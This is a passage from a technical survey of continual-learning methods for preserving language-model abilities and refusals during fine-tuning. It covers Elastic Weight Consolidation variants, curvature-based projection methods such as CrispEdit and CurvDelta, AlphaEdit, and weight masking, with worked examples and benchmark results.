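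To protect refusals during later training, the developer would instead measure $F_i$ on harmful prompts paired with refusals. For several rounds of training, the developer can add the penalties, since a sum of quadratics is another quadratic. Storing the saved weights and Fisher values takes two extra numbers per weight, or about 32 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights at two bytes per number.

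Consider a single weight with an old value of 0. The new task wants it to be 1 and has curvature 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The total loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{10F}{2}\,\theta^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } \theta = \frac{1}{1 + 10F}.$$

With a Fisher value of 1, the weight stops at about 0.09. With a Fisher value of 0.01, it reaches about 0.91. The estimated damage to the old task happens to be the same in both cases, about 0.004. But the new task's loss falls from 0.5 to only 0.41 with the high Fisher value, and to 0.004 with the low one. These results depend on the Fisher value being accurate. If the true curvature is 1 but the estimate is 0.01, the weight still moves to 0.91 and the damage is 0.41, a hundred times the estimated damage.

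A penalty that pulls every weight back equally hard treats these two cases the same. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared it with EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. The uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

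Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for at most one point, which the network earned by reaching human level. Its total score stayed below 1 without EWC. With EWC it learned several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The researchers suspected that some Fisher values were too low, because random changes to weights that the Fisher diagonal marked as irrelevant still hurt performance.

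### How much the choice of Fisher estimate matters

The original EWC paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher diagonal, and later implementations differ. Van de Ven compared five versions on two series of image tasks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), choosing the best $\lambda$ for each version.

| Fisher diagonal computed from | Split MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy |
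|---|---|---|
| All possible labels, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| All possible labels, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| One label sampled from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| Dataset labels (empirical Fisher) | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| Dataset labels, squared batch gradients | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% |

Every version of EWC did far better than not using it. On the photographs, using EWC gained about 14 points, while the best and worst versions differed by 1.6 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance.

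The choice of version had a much larger effect on the required penalty strength, $\lambda$. On the digits, the version that squares batch gradients needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from another paper could therefore end up with almost no penalty, or one that prevents the model from learning.

Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when computing power is limited. That suits a classifier with two labels per task, but not a language model, where the developer has to either sample labels or use the dataset's labels. Those two options differed by only half a point in this experiment.

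### Weak protection for confident outputs

The squared gradients that EWC relies on shrink as a model becomes more confident, and a well-trained model is confident about much of what it has learned. If $p$ is the probability of refusing in the earlier refusal example, the Fisher value for the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. If the developer uses dataset labels instead, and they are all refusals, the value is $(1-p)^2$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0001. The importance of every weight that affects the log-odds shrinks by the same factor, so EWC protects the model's refusals less as they become more reliable.

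The true Fisher is accurate for small changes in the log-odds, which have little effect on the output near $p = 0.99$, but the quadratic approximation underestimates the effect of larger changes. Lowering the log-odds from 4.6 to 0 reduces the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.5, and the KL divergence between the two output distributions is about 0.64. The quadratic approximation gives only 0.10 with the true Fisher value, and 0.001 with the value computed from the dataset labels.

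*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) calls this problem gradient vanishing. Liu and Chang analysed the last layer of an image classifier using dataset labels. The importance of the weights for class $k$ is proportional to $(p_k - y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the classifier is confident and correct, this term is close to zero for every class.

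Their correction, logits reversal, flips the sign of every output score before computing the importance values. Training still uses the normal scores. In the refusal example, this replaces $(1-p)^2$ with $p^2$, so the importance at $p = 0.99$ is 0.98 instead of 0.0001. The new value no longer estimates the loss's curvature. It gives the most protection to examples the model gets confidently right and almost none to those it gets confidently wrong.

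Liu and Chang tested the correction on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages without storing old images. On a subset of ImageNet, with 50 initial classes and ten later groups of five, final accuracy was 5.76% with ordinary EWC and 58.94% with the correction. When they divided the 100 classes evenly into 20 tasks, the gain was smaller, from 5.28% to 17.17%. They also trained a vision-language model on four tasks in sequence. The second task was to judge statements about pairs of photographs. Accuracy on it started at about 73% and fell to 52.13% with EWC and 66.51% with the correction. Accuracy on the last task was about 59% with either method, so the extra protection did not slow new learning.

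The size of these gains partly reflects a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, and van de Ven found that PyCIL is one of several libraries that square batch gradients computed with dataset labels. Importance falls much faster with dataset labels than with the true Fisher. The setting was also harder than van de Ven's, because Liu and Chang's classifiers had to choose among all the classes seen so far, while van de Ven's had a separate output layer for each task.

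### EWC as a constraint on old examples

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives EWC without Bayes' rule or curvature. The derivation starts from the requirement that new training should leave the loss on every old example unchanged. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on old example $n$, a small weight change $\Delta$ alters that loss by about $g_n^\top\Delta$. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives

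$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g_n^\top\Delta\right)^2 = \Delta^\top\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top\right)\Delta .$$

For a language model's usual loss, the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, and keeping only its diagonal gives the common form of EWC. On this view, dataset labels are the right choice, rather than a poor substitute for sampled ones, when the penalty is on changes in the old losses. But the formula also explains why EWC only weakly protects confident outputs. An example with a small gradient contributes almost nothing to the penalty, even if later training could ruin the model's performance on it.

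Wiest's alternative divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's outputs, $s_n$:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{g_n g_n^\top}{s_n + \tau}.$$

Geometrically, this penalises how far an output moves from the set of outputs with the same loss, rather than how much the loss changes. In the refusal example, $s_n$ is $(1-p)^2$, so the confidence factor cancels. The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero, but it also means examples with extremely small gradients still count for little.

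Dividing by $s_n$ also limits the influence of mislabelled data. Wiest trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels flipped. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under the new formula. A few mislabelled answers in a set of refusals could distort ordinary EWC in the same way.

Wiest trained an image model on ten groups of classes in sequence, choosing penalty strengths on separate validation data. Final accuracy was 28.1% without a penalty, 64.2% with EWC and 66.2% with the new formula (95% confidence interval for the improvement over EWC: 0.9 to 3.1 points). In a separate comparison on the same dataset, with settings chosen using the reported scores themselves, Liu and Chang's correction, logits reversal, reached 56.9%, while ordinary EWC reached 59.8%. Their correction is therefore not a reliable improvement outside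 the settings they tested.

The results for language are less encouraging. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on three text tasks in sequence, using all six possible orders and two random seeds. The average final score was 56.97 without any penalty, 57.03 with EWC and 56.92 with the new formula, while training on all the tasks together gave 63.91. Neither penalty prevented the substantial loss from training in sequence. In an earlier comparison on similar tasks, EWC scored about two points higher than plain training, but Wiest had used the reported scores to choose the settings. The newer test covers one small model and no safety data, but it is closer to safety fine-tuning than the image experiments are.

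### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, apply a Fisher penalty to keep a model refusing harmful requests while it learns another task. They begin with an ordinary LoRA update, $\Delta W = AB$. For each layer, they compute an empirical Fisher matrix $F$ and find its eigenvectors. They keep the sharpest ones, enough to cover about 80% of the total curvature, as the columns of a matrix $U$. The update then splits into two parts:

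$$\Delta W_A = UU^\top AB, \qquad \Delta W_T = (I - UU^\top)AB .$$

The method treats $\Delta W_A$ as the part of the update critical for safety and leaves $\Delta W_T$ for learning the task. The Fisher penalty, $\lambda_A\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\rVert^2$, applies only to $\Delta W_A$. Unlike EWC, the method can identify combinations of weights along which the loss curves sharply. It also adds a milder penalty on $\Delta W_T$ and two terms that discourage the two parts from changing the same weights or pointing in similar directions.

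To measure the loss of safety, Das and colleagues built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. Their Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training on summarisation, and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA instead. AlignGuard-LoRA's average scores on a set of language-understanding tests were less than 0.4 points below ordinary LoRA's.

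These refusal rates do not match the paper's headline claim of up to 50% less drift. LoRA lost 19.9 points and AlignGuard-LoRA gained one, so by this measure the drift disappeared. The Fisher penalty seems to account for only part of the benefit, since removing it increased drift by about 17%. If the full method halves LoRA's loss to about 10 points, removing the penalty would raise the loss to nearly 12, still well below 19.9. Removing the split increased drift by 22%.

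A deeper problem is that Das and colleagues compute $F$ from the gradients of the new task's loss, with no safety examples, whereas EWC would compute it from examples of the behaviour to be preserved. They justify their choice by testing updates along individual eigenvectors, and report that updates along eigenvectors with higher curvature reduced refusals more. But a direction with high curvature in the loss for summarisation, for example, may affect many behaviours at once, and restricting changes along such directions could preserve refusals simply because the model changes less. Comparing the method with a uniform penalty that allows equally large updates would help to show whether the choice of directions matters or only the size of the update.

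### EWC in safety and preference training

There are few direct tests of EWC during safety or preference training. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies EWC to a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot first learns socially appropriate navigation, then learns to slow down or stop before a collision. During collision training, EWC protects the earlier behaviour, using Fisher values measured on camera frames from safe situations. This is the procedure for protecting abilities during safety training, though the robot's data are very different from a chat model's.

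The nearest evidence for language models comes from related penalties. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested several ways of limiting change during reinforcement learning from human feedback, including a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values without using Fisher values. These methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward the model earned. EWC should in theory improve this trade-off by leaving unimportant weights free to move, but the experiment did not test that.

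In *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) alternate between instruction training and preference training, with an EWC-style penalty to keep each from undoing the other's effects. Fisher values required too much computation, so they measure the importance of each group of weights by its average squared change during earlier training. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 72.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% after standard training. For dialogue, the figures were 57.1% and 55.6%.

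These gains come from the whole method, including the alternation, and they are gains in answer quality, not safety. The importance measure is also a questionable substitute for curvature. A weight may have moved far because the loss was flat along it, and this method would then hold it in place, while EWC would leave it free to change.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested EWC itself as a way to preserve safety during later fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on maths problems, sentiment classification or code. In some runs the new data also contained harmful examples, as can happen when a company lets customers upload training data. EWC used Fisher values for the safety task and pulled the weights back towards the safety-trained model. They compared it with five other continual-learning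 methods and report that the methods consistently gave lower attack success rates than standard fine-tuning. The best was dark experience replay, which keeps a sample of safety prompts and trains the model to reproduce its original output scores on them.

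## Confining updates to low-curvature directions

EWC lets every weight change but penalizes some changes more than others. Its penalty strength $\lambda$ does not correspond to a specific amount of damage, so a developer learns how much ability a model has lost only after training it. Projection methods instead block updates along the directions in which the reference loss curves most sharply and leave the other directions free.

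### From a tolerance to a set of allowed directions

CrispEdit, the fact-editing method of Ikram and colleagues, starts from a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta, \theta_0) \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $D$ measures how far the model's behaviour on the reference set has changed, and $\varepsilon$ is the change the developer will tolerate. Adding $D$ to the training loss would be simpler, but then every training step would need reference data as well as new data, and the reference set is usually much larger than the set of edits.

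Under the quadratic approximation, the constraint becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top G \Delta \le \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The allowed updates form an ellipsoid that is long in the flat directions and thin in the sharp ones. CrispEdit simplifies this by removing movement along the sharpest eigenvectors and leaving movement along the others unlimited.

The simplified rule differs from the original constraint because projection restricts the direction of an update but not its size. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the tolerance for estimated damage is 0.5. The ellipsoid allows a step of up to 0.1 in the sharp direction or up to 1 in the flat one. Projection allows no movement in the sharp direction, but it would allow a step of 10 in the flat one, for an estimated damage of 50. The damage therefore still depends on the learning rate and the length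 of training.

### Why the model need not have converged

The quadratic form has no gradient term because Ikram and colleagues subtract the part of the loss that is linear in the model's outputs. What remains is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function has risen above its tangent at the starting point. If $z_0$ and $z$ are the model's output scores before and after the update, then

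$$D(z, z_0) = \ell(z) - \ell(z_0) - \nabla \ell(z_0)^\top (z - z_0).$$

The loss $\ell$ and its tangent at $z_0$ have the same value and slope there, so their difference $D$ starts at zero with zero slope, whether or not $\ell$ has a minimum at $z_0$. The gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights is $J^\top\left(\nabla\ell(z) - \nabla\ell(z_0)\right)$, which is zero at the start. The part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the scores contains the same difference of gradients, so it is also zero at the start, leaving exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix.

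Suppose a model's probability of refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If the reference set labels the prompt as one to refuse, the ordinary loss rises by 0.118. If it labels the prompt as one to answer, the loss falls by 0.693, so the change counts as an improvement. The tangent rises by 0.081 in the first case and falls by 0.730 in the second, so the Bregman divergence is 0.037 in both, the same as the KL divergence calculated earlier for this change. The two divergences are always equal with cross-entropy loss, so the reference labels don't affect what $D$ protects.

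### The mask and the projected gradient

Before training, CrispEdit computes the K-FAC factors $A$ and $S$ on the reference set for each weight matrix it will change. It then finds their eigenvectors, $U_{\text{in}}$ for $A$ and $U_{\text{out}}$ for $S$. As before, output eigenvector $i$ and input eigenvector $j$ together give a direction with curvature $\sigma_i \alpha_j$.

An energy threshold $\gamma$ determines which directions to block. Starting from the sharpest, CrispEdit blocks directions until they account for at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the total curvature. If $c$ is the highest curvature among the directions that remain, the mask is

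$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma_i \alpha_j \le c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At each training step, the method projects the gradient matrix $Q$ of the new loss:

$$Q_{\text{proj}} = U_{\text{out}}\left[\left(U_{\text{out}}^\top Q\, U_{\text{in}}\right) \odot M\right] U_{\text{in}}^\top .$$

The inner matrix product rotates the gradient into the eigenvector coordinates. Entry-by-entry multiplication, written $\odot$, sets the blocked components to zero, and the outer matrices rotate the result back. The optimiser then uses $Q_{\text{proj}}$ in place of the ordinary gradient.

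If both factors have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the four directions have curvatures 100, 1, 1 and 0.01. The sharpest direction accounts for just over 98% of the total curvature, so a threshold of $\gamma = 0.98$ sets the cut-off $c$ at 1, blocking that direction and leaving the other three open to updates. CrispEdit stores only the two sets of eigenvectors and the mask, so it doesn't have to build the full projection matrix, which would be as large as the Hessian.

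### AlphaEdit as a stricter special case

*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects a model's existing knowledge without measuring how the loss responds. It belongs to a family of editing methods that treat part of a feed-forward layer as a memory, in which an input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value). AlphaEdit collects the keys of facts to preserve as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. It then multiplies the update by a projection $P$ onto the input directions that none of those keys use. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

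$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0 ,$$

and the layer's output for the preserved facts stays the same however large $\Delta$ is. As Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the method finds the update by solving a least-squares problem that fits the new facts, with penalties for disturbing earlier edits and for making the update large.

Ikram and colleagues prove that the Gauss-Newton approach allows every update that AlphaEdit allows in a given layer. If an update leaves the layer's output unchanged on every reference input, it also leaves the model's final output unchanged, so its Gauss-Newton curvature is zero. The converse fails because an update can change a layer's output without changing the model's final output. Such an update has zero curvature, but AlphaEdit rules it out. In K-FAC terms, AlphaEdit uses $A$ but not $S$. In the example with four directions,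 blocking the input eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 would leave only two directions open, and one of the blocked directions has a curvature of just 1.

The proof applies to exact null spaces, which may be tiny or absent in practice. A layer with 14,336 inputs has no null space once the reference text supplies 14,336 linearly independent input vectors. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Ikram and colleagues argue that its edits only work when this cut-off is so loose that the null space becomes a poor approximation. The proof shows that AlphaEdit has less room to learn, but it doesn't show which method does more damage with the cut-offs people use.

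### A test with the exact Hessian

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute its Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. They compared projections based on the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC and the covariance of layer inputs, testing each at a wide range of energy thresholds.

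Projecting with the exact Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC and EK-FAC gave results reasonably close to those of Gauss-Newton. Input covariance, which uses the same kind of information as AlphaEdit, did clearly worse. This supports using K-FAC where the Hessian is impractical to compute. However, the researchers recalculated the projection in this test whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, whereas CrispEdit calculates it only once, before training, when making a single batch of edits to a language model.

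### Editing 3,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct

In their main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of three datasets, changing one weight matrix in each of five layers. They measured reliability, the share of edited questions that the model then answers as intended. The model wrote its answers freely, and another language model graded them. Earlier studies often used an easier test, supplying the correct answer word by word and checking each prediction. Plain fine-tuning reached 99.1% reliability on the ZsRE dataset under that test, but 46.8% when the model had to write its own answers.

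The table gives the ZsRE results. "With prompt" means a short instruction to answer came before the question. Besides MMLU and IFEval, the capability tests were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Method | Reliability, with prompt | Reliability, question only | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
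| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit kept all five scores within about three points of the original model's. The GSM8K score, from 200 problems, has a standard error of about three points, so the apparent gain may be noise. AlphaEdit lost 28 points on GSM8K and took more than seven hours, while CrispEdit took about four minutes. Projection improved the edits as well as the capability scores. Without it, the fine-tuned model often repeated the new answer over and over, which the grader marked as wrong.

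Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer preserved general ability as well as CrispEdit did, without any curvature estimate. CrispEdit's advantage in this experiment was that it learned more of the edits.

The results on the other two datasets, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, are less favourable to CrispEdit. With a prompt, it was more reliable than AlphaEdit on both. When the model was given only the question, AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact (50.5% against 38.4%) and much better on WikiBigEdit (73.9% against 28.4%), though it again lost more general ability. CrispEdit's results were also weaker on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the model's GSM8K score was unchanged, but its IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8 and its ARC-Challenge score from 52.0 to 42.0.

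### Threshold, reference-set size and repeated edits

Raising the energy threshold $\gamma$ blocks more directions, which should protect more of the model's abilities but leave less room for the edits. On ZsRE, reliability with a prompt peaked at 80.5% with $\gamma = 0.7$ and fell to 37.8% with $\gamma = 0.99$. GSM8K scores stayed between 73.0 and 77.5, even at $\gamma = 0.5$. Ikram and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the threshold, but on CounterFact, $\gamma = 0.5$ reduced GSM8K to 43.5 and IFEval to 50.4, while $\gamma = 0.9$ preserved both.

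The main comparison used 0.7 on ZsRE and 0.9 on CounterFact, the values with the highest reliability in these sweeps. The competing methods ran with published default settings, so part of CrispEdit's lead may come from tuning.

Preserving general ability took little reference text. Without projection, the GSM8K score fell to 50.0. Ten Wikipedia samples raised it to 57.5, and 50 samples raised it to 74.0, about the same as the original model. It stayed near that level with up to 100,000 samples. One likely reason is that K-FAC gets an input vector from every token, so even 50 samples supply thousands of vectors. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 500 also made the edits more reliable, from 69.8% to 78.4% with a prompt and from 24.9% to 54.4% with the question only. With 100,000 samples, reliability was 69.9% and 54.2%, respectively. These tests did not vary the subject of the reference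 text.

A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, handles edits that arrive in batches. After each batch, it computes K-FAC factors for the new edits and averages them into the stored ones, so later updates also avoid directions that matter for earlier edits. The developer doesn't have to keep the old training examples. After 3,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100, reliability with a prompt was 71.1%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The edited model scored 74.0 on GSM8K.

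AlphaEdit fixes its null space in advance and seems to run out of capacity for new edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced its main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. In Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99% of edits at 2,000 edits but only 49% at 5,000, no better than chance. The share rose to 69% at 10,000, for reasons they could not establish. AlphaEdit did even worse when Ikram and colleagues tested it on 10,000 ZsRE edits, with 0.3% reliability and a GSM8K score of zero. CrispEdit reached 77.4% reliability and a GSM8K score of 71.0.

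AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two model families outside its original tests. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan attribute the failure to a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer, which rescales the update in a way that the method's formula does not account for.

### How Adam can undo the projection

CrispEdit projects the gradient, but the weight change also depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, each step is a multiple of the projected gradient, so it stays in the allowed space. But Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's gradient size, which can change the step's direction and take it outside that space.

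Suppose the only allowed direction for two weights is (2, −1) and the blocked direction is (1, 2). The projected gradient is then always a multiple of (2, −1). On its first step, Adam divides each component by its own size, so the step becomes a multiple of (1, −1). This can be written as

$$(1, -1) = 0.6\,(2, -1) - 0.2\,(1, 2).$$

The step's component in the blocked direction makes up a tenth of the step's squared length. If the curvature is 100 in the blocked direction and 1 in the allowed one, that component accounts for more than 90% of the estimated damage.

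Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, avoid this problem by building the projection into the update itself. Their method freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a separate matrix $\delta$ of the same shape. The model always runs with

$$W = W_0 + P_{\text{out}}\,\delta\,P_{\text{in}},$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ remove the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors. Adam can change $\delta$ in any way, because the projections remove the blocked components before the update reaches the model. A low-rank version, CurvLoRA, replaces $\delta$ with the product $BA$ of two small trainable matrices, as in LoRA. The update becomes $(P_{\text{out}}B)(AP_{\text{in}})$, so the two small matrices can be projected separately.

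### A simpler mask that blocks more directions

Separate projections on each side also change which directions are available. CrispEdit judges each direction by the product of its two eigenvalues, while CurvDelta requires both eigenvectors to be outside the leading group. With eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 on each side, the two masks are:

| Output eigenvalue | Input eigenvalue | Curvature | CrispEdit, cut-off of 1 | CurvDelta |
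|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | blocked | blocked |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | allowed | blocked |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | allowed | blocked |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | allowed | allowed |

CrispEdit keeps three of the four directions and CurvDelta keeps one. In a large layer, CurvDelta usually blocks a much smaller proportion. Removing the leading 100 eigenvectors on each side of the 59-million-weight layer would block about 3% of its directions. Although CurvDelta blocks more directions than CrispEdit, it needs to store only the leading eigenvectors, not the full sets and the mask. In one unlearning run, CurvDelta took 1,004 seconds, including the curvature estimate, compared with 2,482 for CrispEdit and 537 for plain fine-tuning.

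If $\kappa$ is the highest curvature among the directions in which a layer may still change, the estimated damage from changing that layer is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$. Xiao and colleagues present this as a preservation guarantee. But training does not limit the size of $\Delta W$, so a developer still has to train the model before checking whether the update meets the tolerance. The bound also depends on the quadratic approximation, which gave estimates far below the KL divergence that Xiao and colleagues measured.

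### CurvDelta's results in learning and unlearning

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 100,000 examples of either maths or code, using 256 web texts as the reference set. The table gives the average score on the new task, then the average on three tests of general knowledge.

| Method | Maths: new task | Maths: knowledge | Code: new task | Code: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
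| Full fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| LoRA | 34.2 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.5 |

CurvDelta kept more knowledge than CrispEdit in both cases. In maths, however, it learned slightly less than CrispEdit, and mixing the reference texts into the training data did slightly better than CurvDelta on both measures. For code, CurvLoRA was no better than ordinary LoRA at preserving knowledge. On Gemma-3-1B, a smaller Google model, CurvDelta learned more maths than CrispEdit and kept about the same amount of knowledge. Xiao and colleagues do not list CrispEdit among the methods whose learning rates they tuned for these tests, which may have put CrispEdit at a disadvantage.

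The unlearning experiments tested whether specific knowledge could be removed while keeping the rest. In TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen part of the data. Xiao and colleagues used the remaining data as the reference set. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to forget a tenth of the authors, its utility score, which summarises performance on everything else, fell from 62.7 to 38.9 with full fine-tuning and to 42.0 with CrispEdit. With CurvDelta it was 63.2, compared with 64.6 for a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. CurvDelta also came slightly closer to the retrained model's behaviour on the forgotten material.

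These figures come from one unlearning loss, SimNPO, and the results depend heavily on the choice of loss. With another loss, GradDiff, CurvDelta kept utility high, but the model behaved nothing like the retrained one on the forgotten authors. On MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning the text of books, CurvDelta with SimNPO preserved slightly more of the other knowledge than CrispEdit did with the same loss (55.8 against 53.8). With a third loss, NPO, it preserved less than CrispEdit (51.3 against 59.2). The retrained model scored 68.6.

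### Whether the choice of directions matters

The AlignGuard-LoRA results did not show whether a restricted update preserves behaviour only because it changes the model less. To test this, Xiao and colleagues used TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and replaced the low-curvature space with the same number of either random or high-curvature directions. At the highest learning rate, both alternatives reduced utility and still produced less forgetting than the low-curvature version. This is good evidence that measured curvature identified useful directions, though it comes from one model and one unlearning task.

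Another experiment isolated the effect of Adam by applying CurvDelta's projections to the gradient instead of the update. At two learning rates, utility was 66.1 and 65.1 with gradient projection, and 66.3 and 65.6 with CurvDelta. CurvDelta improved forgetting more noticeably than utility. In the main results for the same model and task, CrispEdit's utility was 61.5, about four points lower than either version. The stricter mask therefore probably explains more of CurvDelta's utility advantage over CrispEdit than projecting the update does, although differences in tuning could also contribute.

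### Singular vectors as a cheaper proxy

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids estimating curvature altogether. It computes the singular value decomposition of each original weight matrix, which finds the input and output directions that the matrix amplifies most. If $V_k$ and $U_k$ hold the top $k$ of each, the method adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\lVert U_k^\top (W - W_0) V_k \rVert^2$$

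to the training loss. This discourages changes to how the matrix maps its strongest input directions to its strongest output directions, while leaving all other changes free. Like EWC, it is a soft penalty, but it needs no reference data. If $k$ covers the whole matrix, it becomes a uniform pull back towards the original weights.

The proxy depends on strong singular directions also being sharp, which is only partly true. In the first attention layer of three models, the top 5% block of singular directions contained about 20% of the squared gradient. That is four times what an even spread would give, but most of the squared gradient lies outside the block. The default of $k = 768$ penalises only 3.5% of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

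In all three models, fine-tuning on maths with the penalty gave slightly higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning, both on maths and on the average of six other tests. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average on the other tests fell from 47.3 to 41.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8 with the penalty. The penalty therefore prevented about a quarter of the drop and took 6% more computing time.

### Evidence from safety tests

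Neither Ikram and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report an experiment on safety training. Ikram and colleagues mention editing out harmful outputs only as future work. It remains untested whether a model can learn to refuse harmful requests through updates confined to directions where the loss on general text is flat, or whether refusals would survive later training confined to directions where the loss on harmful prompts is flat.

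Suresh and Hariharan tested how AlphaEdit, a related method for editing facts in a model, affects safety. They used XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score stayed stable for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Its reading comprehension collapsed at about the same point, so the drop may reflect a general breakdown more than a specific loss of refusals.

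*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports safety benchmark scores for its maths-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 59.4 to 57.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and rose to 60.6 with the penalty. The penalty made little difference for the Qwen models. The 7B model's score fell from 73.0 to 70.3 without it and to 70.5 with it, and the 3B model's score fell from 65.9 to 60.0 without it and to 60.8 with it.

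## Choosing individual weights to train or freeze

A mask gives each weight a 1 if training may change it and a 0 otherwise. At every step, training multiplies each weight's gradient by its mask value, without first rotating the gradient into new coordinates as projection methods do. For a model with eight billion weights, the mask takes up one gigabyte at one bit per weight.

### From scores to a mask

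A developer who wants a safety mask would typically:

1. Score every weight on safety data, usually harmful prompts paired with refusals.
2. Score every weight again on general data, using the same formula.
3. Rank the weights by each score and mark the top share, such as the top 1% for safety and the top 2% for general ability.
4. Drop any weight from the safety set that is also in the general set.
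5. Train only the remaining safety weights to make the model safer, or freeze them while the model learns another task.

Some methods skip the general data, so they can select weights that matter for safety but that the model also needs for something else. Some rank the weights in each matrix separately, so every matrix contributes the same share. Others rank all the model's weights together, which lets the chosen weights cluster in certain matrices but makes the ranking sensitive to differences in scale between layers. The same scores can also compare larger units, such as layers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses the empirical Fisher to choose which layers of Llama models to train on maths and code.

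### What the common scores measure

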